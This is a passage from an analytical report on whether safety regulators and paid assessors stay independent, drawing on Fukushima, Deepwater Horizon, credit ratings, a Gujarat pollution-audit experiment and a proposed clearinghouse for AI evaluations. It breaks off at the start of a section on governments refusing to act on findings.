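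An easier option is to publish refusals. The FDA long kept its rejection letters confidential, but the consumer newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* reports that the agency released more than 200 of them in July 2025. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026) recommends that the agency also acknowledge which applications it has received. Companies may object that such disclosure helps their competitors. Publishing a refusal also exposes the decision to pressure from investors and patients, who may be wrong about the drug.

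Deadlines make delay visible, but their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. Under a 1938 law, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days, so an overworked agency would miss dangerous drugs. If the default were refusal, an overworked agency would instead raise false alarms by blocking safe drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn preferred hiring more reviewers. Psychiatric Times quotes their view that this could make reviews just as efficient without the extra safety risk, though it would require money for salaries.

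Leaver's results support longer terms and fewer appointments of people in mid-career, who have future employers to impress. Paying for consumer groups to take part would also give the regulator critics on both sides. But Leaver did not recommend jobs for life, because very long terms might encourage corruption, even though the study didn't find any.

Finally, a body can make its decision easier to reverse. Wardell proposed releasing some drugs early, but only to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor them. A false alarm then does less harm because some patients still get the drug, and a miss does less harm because fewer people take it before the problem is found. But someone must later be willing to withdraw the drug. Of the 52 cancer drugs that took the FDA's faster route between 2011 and 2020, 33 later won full approval for their original use and 11 lost approval for it. The other eight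 were still awaiting a final decision, and patients were still taking them.

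## Do safety regulators stay independent of the industries they watch?

Regulators can be overcautious because they fear being blamed for missing a problem. They can also miss problems because they have been captured, meaning they have come to serve the industry they were set up to watch. People allege capture after almost every large industrial accident, but proving it is much harder.

### What counts as proof

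Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who claims that an agency is captured should therefore show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the statement wrong
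2. that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
3. that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, hard enough to explain a good part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive or gained from a policy does not prove that it captured the regulator, since an industry can also gain from a rule that serves the public or from an official's mistake. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated US railways, because he expected it to increasingly adopt the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer predicted.

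Critics think this standard is too high. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss could not name a single case that indisputably meets it. The main difficulty is determining what the public interest requires. Engstrom (2013) observes that a claim of capture depends on knowing what the agency would have done if it had served the public, which is hard to establish. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggested measuring the public interest by what the legislature told the agency to do. That should make capture easier to prove for safety triggers than for most regulation. If a rule says what must happen at a given threshold, and the regulator avoids finding out whether a plant has reached it, we can see the shift away from the public interest without a theory of the public good.

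Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, and strong if the public would gain from scrapping or replacing it.

### How an industry gains influence

The most familiar threat to regulators' independence is that officials who hope to work for an industry have a reason not to offend it. Two former directors of the US offshore drilling regulator went on to lead an industry association, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*. But companies also hire people who know the rules well, and officials can show that knowledge by enforcing the rules strictly. Banning officials from moving to industry also makes it harder to recruit people who understand the technology.

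An industry can also gain influence because the regulator needs its information. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, this dependence can give a firm real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, even if everyone is honest.

Some agencies have a second duty, such as promoting the industry or collecting revenue from it. Such an agency bears part of the cost whenever it orders a shutdown, so it isn't an independent body, however upright its staff. (Assessors who live on fees from the firms they assess have a similar problem.)

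The last route is a shared outlook, which James Kwak calls cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Regulators who spend their careers among industry engineers may adopt their assumptions without noticing, and the same could happen to evaluators embedded in AI companies. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this counts as capture only if firms set out to shape the regulator's views and the public suffers as a result.

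These routes of industry influence need different remedies. Banning officials from taking industry jobs does nothing about an agency's duty to collect royalties, and moving that duty to another body doesn't help an inspector who can't understand the equipment. Companies can also threaten to sue, and *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2019) lists the threat of judicial review alongside the revolving door.

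### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission (NAIIC) to investigate the 2011 accident, and the commission reported in July 2012.

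In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body separate from NISA, tightened its guideline on earthquakes and the tsunamis they cause. NISA told the power companies to check their plants against it by June 2009. TEPCO sent in interim reports that covered the reactor buildings and only a few other important systems, then postponed its own deadline to January 2016 without asking anyone. NAIIC found that NISA knew the checks and the strengthening work were needed but did not insist on either. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not strengthened any of the three oldest reactors.

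NISA also knew what a large tsunami could do. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) describes an August 2006 paper written after a study session that NISA and several power companies attended. According to the paper, a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings and knock out the power equipment. TEPCO (2012) disputed reports that it had ignored a warning, saying the study grew out of flooding problems at plants in the United States and India. Studying the effects of a 14-metre wave doesn't show that one is likely, but in 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company did not give NISA that figure until four days before the disaster.

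NISA treated the risk of a total power failure even more lightly. According to NAIIC, NISA told the companies that they did not need to plan for one because the probability was small, then asked them to write the justification for this decision. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get the evidence after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

NISA never determined that Fukushima Daiichi's defences fell short of the 2006 guideline. If it had, TEPCO would have come under pressure to build a higher sea wall, waterproof the electrical rooms, put spare generators on higher ground, or shut down the reactors until it had done so. TEPCO might have resisted, because Japanese law did not yet clearly let regulators apply new standards to old reactors.

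Judges have disagreed about whether government intervention would have prevented the Fukushima accident. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable to people who had fled. The majority reasoned that the government would probably have ordered a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami, and that the actual tsunami was so much larger that it would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge thought the government could also have required waterproofing, which would probably have worked. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, believed that emergency measures the United States adopted after the September 11 attacks might have prevented the accident. NISA, the nuclear regulator, knew of these measures but had not passed them on to TEPCO, the plant's operator.

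The case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The guideline provides a measure of the public interest, and the missed deadline shows the shift away from it. NAIIC also documented a long lobbying campaign by the power companies' association, which wanted to avoid lawsuits and costly changes to existing reactors. But NISA had its own reasons to go along, since admitting a new danger would have contradicted its assurances to the public that nuclear plants were safe. NAIIC also found that TEPCO itself tended to obey the economy ministry. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure came from the industry capturing the state and how much from the state already wanting the same thing.

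### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. BP, the oil company in charge of the well, was almost six weeks behind schedule and about $58 million over budget.

The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior. It sold drilling leases, approved wells, inspected rigs, and collected about $13 billion a year from the industry. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported in January 2011. Its co-chair, Bob Graham, said the agency's conflicting duties had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

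MMS had too few inspectors and too little expertise. The Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011) quotes Graham saying the department lacked the in-house experts to enforce its own rules.

Many of those rules came from the industry. The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote technical standards for offshore drilling and also lobbied for the companies that would have to meet them. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* recounts that the commission thought this lobbying compromised API's role in setting standards. In 1991 MMS began trying to make every operator run a formal safety management programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* quotes the commission's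 finding that the industry and sceptical officials repeatedly delayed and blocked the plan. The programmes were still voluntary in April 2010. A week after the explosion, Van Ryan (2010) gave API's side in *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, writing that API supported such programmes but thought MMS's proposal, which adopted only parts of an API standard, would work against safety.

On the day of the accident, the crew was preparing to seal the well and leave it for later use. To check whether the cement they had pumped to the bottom would hold, they ran a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flows in. The pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, which suggested a leak. The crew explained this away and relied on a second pipe that showed no flow, then began replacing the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with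 lighter seawater.

No regulator had to decide whether the well had passed its negative-pressure test. The National Commission found that MMS did not require the test or specify how to carry it out, and had no detailed rules on testing the cement. If someone had determined that the test had failed, BP would have had to repair the cement before removing the mud. A regulator might also have misread the results, since experienced drillers did, but a rule written beforehand could have defined a pass and made a bad reading harder to explain away.

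MMS did make one relevant decision a few days earlier, when it let BP set a second cement plug about 3,300 feet below the sea floor, though the norm was no more than 1,000 feet. To set a plug that deep, the crew had to remove much more mud first. If MMS had refused, BP would have had to change its plan or justify the risk. The government also had stronger powers, including the Interior Secretary's authority to cancel leases and permits, which the Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) discusses.

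Capture is harder to prove at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) than at Fukushima. The industry plainly pushed against stricter rules, but Congress had told the Interior Department to develop offshore oil quickly as well as safely, so an agency that favoured production was following part of its instructions. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* emphasises that politicians and the public wanted the oil and the revenue. In 2001 the White House's energy task force had complained that environmental rules were delaying projects. The commission did not blame MMS alone. It found that Congress had supported offshore drilling for years without considering any legislation on the added dangers of deep water.

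### After the reforms

NISA and MMS were both part of ministries that wanted the regulated industries to grow. Neither was independent to begin with, so their failures are more evidence of how regulators perform without independence than of how well independence lasts. The reforms that followed are a better test of whether it lasts.

Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, NISA, and in September 2012 set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent. The authority answers to no ministry that promotes nuclear power, and it can apply new standards to old reactors. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, the first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. The rules forbid important nuclear facilities above an active fault, and the owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not show that a fault near the reactor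 was inactive or stopped short of it. The company had also altered geological records during the review. The reactor had to stay shut unless the company proved it was safe, so the authority did not have to prove that the fault was dangerous.

A regulator in NISA's position would probably have found a reason to wait for more surveys. But the new authority still depends on what companies tell it. In September 2026, Chubu Electric withdrew its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka. *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an independent committee found staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data they sent to the regulator. The manipulation had gone on for years, and the company's president and chairperson resigned over it (AsiaOne, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*,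 2026). Moving the regulator out of the economy ministry resolved its conflict of duties but did not give it its own evidence about the ground under each plant.

Political pressure on the authority is also growing. In July 2026 the government reaffirmed a policy of making "maximum use" of nuclear power and set a target of replacing up to 14 reactors by the 2050s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). The authority's next costly refusal will test its independence more than Tsuruga 2 did, because that reactor's owner had damaged its own case.

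The United States made smaller changes. In May 2010 the Interior Secretary ordered MMS split into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office. The commission's co-chairs told ENR that this did not go far enough, because the people responsible for leasing and safety still reported to the same senior official. The commission wanted a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term, but Congress did not create one.

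The campaign group Oceana (2011) claimed that the government was still rubber-stamping drilling plans. Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that the reorganised safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The rules have also changed with the party in power. The Obama administration tightened the requirements for controlling wells in 2016, the Trump administration relaxed several in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some in 2023. The split relieved the people who judge safety of the duty to collect revenue, but they still take instructions from politicians who may want more drilling.

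### Capture by others

If ministers direct a safety regulator to favour production, the result may look just like capture by industry. Whether we should call it capture depends partly on what voters knew. A government that wins an election on a promise of more drilling has some right to expect its agencies to help, but it can't claim that voters accepted a danger nobody told them about. A minister can also avoid giving any instruction by choosing commissioners who already favour production.

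Established companies may want stricter regulation if it keeps competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market, received 79 applications from would-be airlines between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closest to proof of capture, but they still find the evidence of the airlines' own role elusive. For a safety trigger, this kind of capture would produce false alarms about newcomers' products, or tests so expensive that only large companies could afford them.

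The economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile companies stopped calling for changes to a US rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and suggested that they now liked the rule because it made it harder for new competitors to enter the market. In reply, Carpenter and Moss caution that rules also survive because of inertia, public support, or a political system that makes change difficult.

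Trade unions and campaign groups can also capture a regulator, if they value safety or the environment more than the public does and get the regulator to follow their priorities. In Japan, pressure from campaigners seems to have contributed to misses rather than the false alarms we might expect. NAIIC found that regulators and power companies both feared lawsuits by opponents of nuclear power. This gave NISA another reason not to announce that a plant needed better tsunami defences, since opponents could have used the announcement in court as proof that the plant was unsafe.

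### What disaster inquiries can't show

Governments hold inquiries after disasters but rarely investigate a regulator that let an industry delay its safety work for ten years without an accident. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* also warns that disasters may look like the result of capture when they are not. Inquiries alone therefore can't settle whether regulators stay independent.

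Suppose 200 safety regulators work for a decade, ten of them preside over a disaster, and inquiries find that eight of those ten were captured by the industries they oversaw. How strongly this suggests that capture causes disasters depends on how many of the other 190 were also captured.

| | If 160 of the 200 were captured | If 40 of the 200 were captured |
|---|---|---|
| **Disasters under captured regulators** | 8 of 160 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
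| **Disasters under the rest** | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 160 (1.25%) |

The ten inquiries would have the same findings in both cases, even though capture makes no difference in one and makes a disaster 16 times as likely in the other.

Investigators also know which disaster happened. After a tsunami, they search the regulator's files for warnings about tsunamis, but any regulator's files contain many warnings about things that never happened. Delaying action on one warning may have seemed reasonable when the regulator had dozens of urgent jobs, even if the delay looks inexcusable afterwards.

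Comparing plants under the same regulator avoids some of these problems. NISA also supervised the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the centre of the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner had chosen to build it 14.8 metres above sea level, and the reactors shut down safely. Tokai, further south, belonged to Japan Atomic Power, which later altered the records at Tsuruga. The company had raised a wall around Tokai's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government revised its tsunami forecast. The wave reached 5.4 metres, and enough of the pumps survived to keep the reactor cool. Because NISA was weak, each plant's safety depended on its owner's judgement, which was good at Onagawa and Tokai.

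The National Commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both, under different regulators. This suggests that regulation matters, but most of the deaths came from ordinary workplace accidents. The commission distinguished workplace safety from the control of rare, catastrophic hazards such as blowouts, and a company can be good at one and bad at the other. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of regulatory capture, because European regulators used different rules. In Britain, for example, an operator had to make a detailed case that its installation was safe.

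A better study would choose its regulators before anyone knew which of them would have a disaster. Researchers would record how closely each was tied to its industry, then count false alarms and near misses as well as accidents. They could also ask outside engineers what they would have decided in a random sample of old determinations, with the outcomes removed. If regulators with close ties to industry missed more triggers than others with similar plants and budgets, that would be good evidence that capture matters. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster, so it could have supplied some of this evidence. Researchers could have checked whether NISA let companies neglect safety work most where they lobbied hardest, or just where its staff were busiest. But NAIIC found that NISA had kept no records of its instructions to companies to reconsider their tsunami defences.

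## What happens when the assessed firm chooses and pays its assessor

Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, gave way to the country's power companies even though they could not hire or dismiss it. Auditors and credit rating agencies are in a weaker position because the firms they assess choose and pay them, and a firm that dislikes their findings can hire someone else the next year.

Letting a firm choose and pay its assessor can inflate results in two ways. The assessor may report more favourable findings than it believes in order to keep the client, or the firm may shop for the most favourable assessor. Shopping inflates results even when every assessor is honest, so making assessors honest may not be enough.

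### When shading pays

Suppose an engineering firm expects to earn $1 million in profit from a client over the next ten years, and will lose that client if it reports that a plant has crossed a safety limit. If a false report has a 5% chance of coming to light, lying pays unless exposure would cost the engineers more than $20 million. In general, an assessor that cares only about money will be honest when

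*qR* > *V*,

where *q* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, *R* is what exposure would cost the assessor, and *V* is the value of keeping the client.

Most professionals also care about doing their job properly, but an assessor can usually favor the client without lying outright, for example by accepting its explanation of an awkward reading or choosing the more lenient of two defensible methods.

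*V* is large when an assessor has few clients. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites a sample of subprime mortgage securities in which 12 arrangers, the firms that put the deals together, accounted for 80% of the business. A rating agency that annoyed one of them risked a good share of its income. Assessors of frontier AI models would have even fewer large clients.

### Shopping among honest assessors

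Suppose a company must withdraw a product if its safety score falls below a limit. The company asks several laboratories to measure the score and publishes only the highest result. Every laboratory is honest and right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point.

Two such laboratories will differ by 1.13 points on average. The midpoint of their results is right on average, so the higher result will be too high by an average of half the gap, or 0.56 points. This error grows as the company approaches more laboratories.

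| Laboratories approached | Average error in the best result | Chance that at least one passes a product 1 point below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 too high | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 too high | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 too high | 58% |

By approaching five laboratories instead of one, the company raises the chance of a miss from 16% to 58%, and nobody has lied.

The company gains less from shopping around if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors comes from a method they all share, the best of five results is only 0.82 too high on average. But a flaw in the shared method could make all five results wrong.

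The inflation also grows with the size of the errors. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the best of five would be 2.3 too high, and if it were 0.1, shopping would hardly matter. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings became inflated only in the 2000s, though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argued that agencies had little to disagree about when bonds were simple, but as securities became more complex, honest ratings varied more and issuers gained more by shopping. By the same reasoning, AI developers should gain most from shopping when a model is new and evaluators don't yet agree on how to test it.

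Readers who knew that the company had approached five laboratories could subtract 1.16 from the published score, but they usually don't know how many it approached. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who admitted in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

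Bolton and colleagues model shading and shopping together. An agency examines an investment and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Only some investors recognize inflated ratings. An agency that gives a good rating to an investment that later defaults loses some of its reputation. In this model, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance of a good rating. Ratings also become more inflated in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and defaults are less likely to expose a bad rating.

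### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay their own assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could measure factories' actual emissions themselves. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already let the regulator decertify dishonest auditors and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

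Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
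- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover an honest audit. Plants in the old system paid about $480 on average, though a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about $800.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

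Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants in the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. The low fees suggest that some auditors had never taken readings at all.

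Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for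 them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks together. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, but something else might have changed at the same time.

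Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a plant that wasn't assigned an auditor could keep looking for a lenient one. This is plausible, and a government that copied only one part couldn't count on an 80% reduction. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people re-checking them might eventually collude.

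### Evidence from credit ratings

Rating agencies used to charge investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In between, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Since both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy is unlikely to explain the rise. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The increase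 lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had just been correcting ratings that were too harsh before 1974, other bonds' ratings should have risen too. The study doesn't directly test whether the earlier ratings were too harsh, so the higher ones could still have been more accurate.

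Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each CDO into slices, the safest of which was repaid first. A CDO was worth more to the bank if a larger slice of it earned the top rating, AAA. The finance researchers John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency used a model to estimate how large the AAA slice should be, then often made it larger than the model's estimate. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments were later downgraded the most.

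Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that the agency's surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team that rated new deals, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This looks like shading, since both teams worked for the same agency, though shopping could explain part of it because banks would have bought only the favorable ratings.

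Bolton and colleagues cite other studies that fit their model. These found that agencies rated the products of large issuers more favourably, that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, and that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, so the ratings still put investments in roughly the right order. That order helps an investor choose between two bonds, but it is much less useful for a trigger, which depends on a fixed level. If an agency rates every bond one category too high, the order is still correct, but a rule that makes a pension fund sell any bond below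 a certain rating will take effect too late.

The Progressive Policy Institute's doubts about the alternatives are better supported. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. Some investors, such as insurers, must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. They may therefore want a risky bond to get a higher rating than it deserves, so that they can earn its high yield without holding the extra capital. Changing who pays doesn't help if the new payer also gains from a finding that the trigger has not been met.

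### When reputation is enough

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that an assessor's signature is worth buying only if people trust it, so an assessor caught shading loses its other clients too, which makes *R* large. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, shows how large *R* can be. *Reputation Effects in the Market of Certifiers* (Tóth, 2014) used that collapse to test whether companies prefer dishonest auditors, and found that auditors with worse signs of quality lost business.

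Reputation mattered somewhat even in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors chosen by the plants they audited. Fifteen of them underreported pollution on average, though the gap was too large to put down to chance for only seven. A few were accurate and stayed in business. Plants that hired accurate auditors faced fewer costly penalties, perhaps because the regulator knew which auditors to believe. Accurate auditors also seemed to earn more, but with so few auditors the difference in fees could be due to chance. It seems that clean plants hired accurate auditors to gain a good name, while most other plants hired auditors who would report leniently.

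Reputation therefore works best when errors come to light quickly, when the people relying on a report can tell good assessors from bad, and when no single client matters much to the assessor. Company accounts sometimes meet these conditions, because a business that has run out of cash can't hide it for long. Rare disasters usually don't meet them, because an assessor who wrongly passes a plant with a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year will probably have retired before anyone finds out. *R* is also limited, because an assessor can't lose more than it owns, even if the disaster costs a hundred times that.

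Reputation sometimes makes matters worse, because an assessor has a reputation with the public and also with its clients, who may prefer leniency. Bouvard and Levy (2018) showed that concern for reputation can lead a certifier to provide less accurate information. They also found that adding a rival certifier improves accuracy if each seller can use only one, but can reduce it if sellers can collect several certificates.

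### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on shading | Effect on shopping | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Weakens it, since the firm can't replace a strict assessor | Stops it | Poor assessors get as much work as good ones |
| Pooled fees | Weakens it, since the fee doesn't come from the client | None, if the firm still chooses | Whoever controls the pool gains influence |
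| Re-checks | Raises the chance of exposure | Little | Someone must be able to measure the truth |
| Disclosing every assessor approached | Little | Lets readers correct for it | Firms can sound out assessors informally |
| Public assessors | Removes the client's fee | Stops it, if there is only one | Politicians or industry may still influence them |

Random assignment deals with both problems, but it can waste expertise. An assessor may need months to understand a large bank or an AI company, and a new assessor every year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. The organiser could also restore the incentive to be accurate by giving more work to assessors who do well in re-checks.

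The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a plan by Senator Al Franken under which a new board would choose the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. Critics feared that agencies with guaranteed work would have little reason to improve, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea but left it considerable discretion over what to do next. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it never set up an assignment system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

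India went further in August 2025 by issuing national rules that require environmental auditors to be selected at random, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, but only with written reasons and a senior official's approval. Giving officials this power guards against a corrupt auditor but also lets them protect a favoured plant. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audits.

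Pooled fees do little if the plant still chooses its auditor. It can pick the one most likely to pass it, so auditors who want work have a reason to be lenient. A pool is more useful when someone other than the plant assigns the auditor. It also needs a neutral manager, which is why Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independent non-profit organisation with clear rules on who qualifies as an assessor.

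Re-checks have a mixed record without the other reforms. After Enron, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, but companies still hire and pay those auditors. Re-checks also work better when the measurement can be repeated. Engineers can measure a factory's emissions again within days, and a second team can repeat a test of whether an AI model helps people make a weapon. But nobody can re-measure the chance of an accident that has never happened, so re-checking that estimate only compares one judgement with another.

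A company can easily disclose every assessor it approached, and doing so can turn shopping into an advantage. If the company with five laboratories had to publish all five results, readers could average them. The average would be unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, compared with 1 point for a single laboratory. But if the laboratories were shading their results, the average would be as biased as they were.

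A 2008 agreement shows why it helps to treat shading and shopping as separate problems. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, persuaded the three main rating agencies to charge up front, so that they would be paid whatever they found. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this stops shading, but issuers can still shop unless the agencies must also disclose every rating an issuer requests. Even then, an issuer could ask informally what rating to expect and never make a formal request. Up-front fees may also give agencies less reason to invest in accurate methods.

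A public assessor doesn't risk losing a client over an unfavorable finding. But it may still follow its minister's wishes, as NISA did, and it may struggle to hire specialists. It is also an odd choice when the government owns the plant under assessment.

### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, combines several of these remedies. It says that claims about the safety of AI systems still rely entirely on tests by developers or by outsiders the developers select. That is slightly too strong, since the British and American governments have tested some models, but developers do choose most of their private assessors.

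The proposal would have Congress create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, provide them with steady funding from industry fees, and assign them to audits. Developers would no longer pick their own auditors, so they could not shop for audits within the scheme. An auditor would also have less reason to slant a report in the developer's favor, because its next job would come from the clearinghouse.

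The fee scheme's weak point is that it is opt-in. A developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out. If developers can leave after a bad report, the pressure to be lenient returns, because the clearinghouse could lose a large part of its income even though no single auditor would lose a client. Congress could prevent this by making participation compulsory, or governments and large customers could refuse to buy from developers that stay out. US bills to license private AI assessors raise the same question of who should pay.

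The clearinghouse is partly a response to *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to weaken neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. Private auditors would do the technical work outside the government, but the President could probably still dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse. An administration that wanted a particular model released could then pressure whoever chose the auditor. Assigning auditors by a published lottery would make that harder, though the clearinghouse would still decide which auditors could enter.

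## Do governments act on independent findings when it is costly?

Choosing assessors by lottery would make it harder for a government to influence a finding, but the government could still decline to act on it. Governments can also change the rules that bind them, as Congress did when the 1985 deficit law required cuts that lawmakers were unwilling to make.

A government can override a finding by refusing to take the required action, redefining the trigger, replacing or silencing the decider, or using an escape clause already in the rule. A refusal leaves the finding in public view, where opponents can use it. Silencing the decider does more damage because it also prevents later findings.

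### Refusing to act

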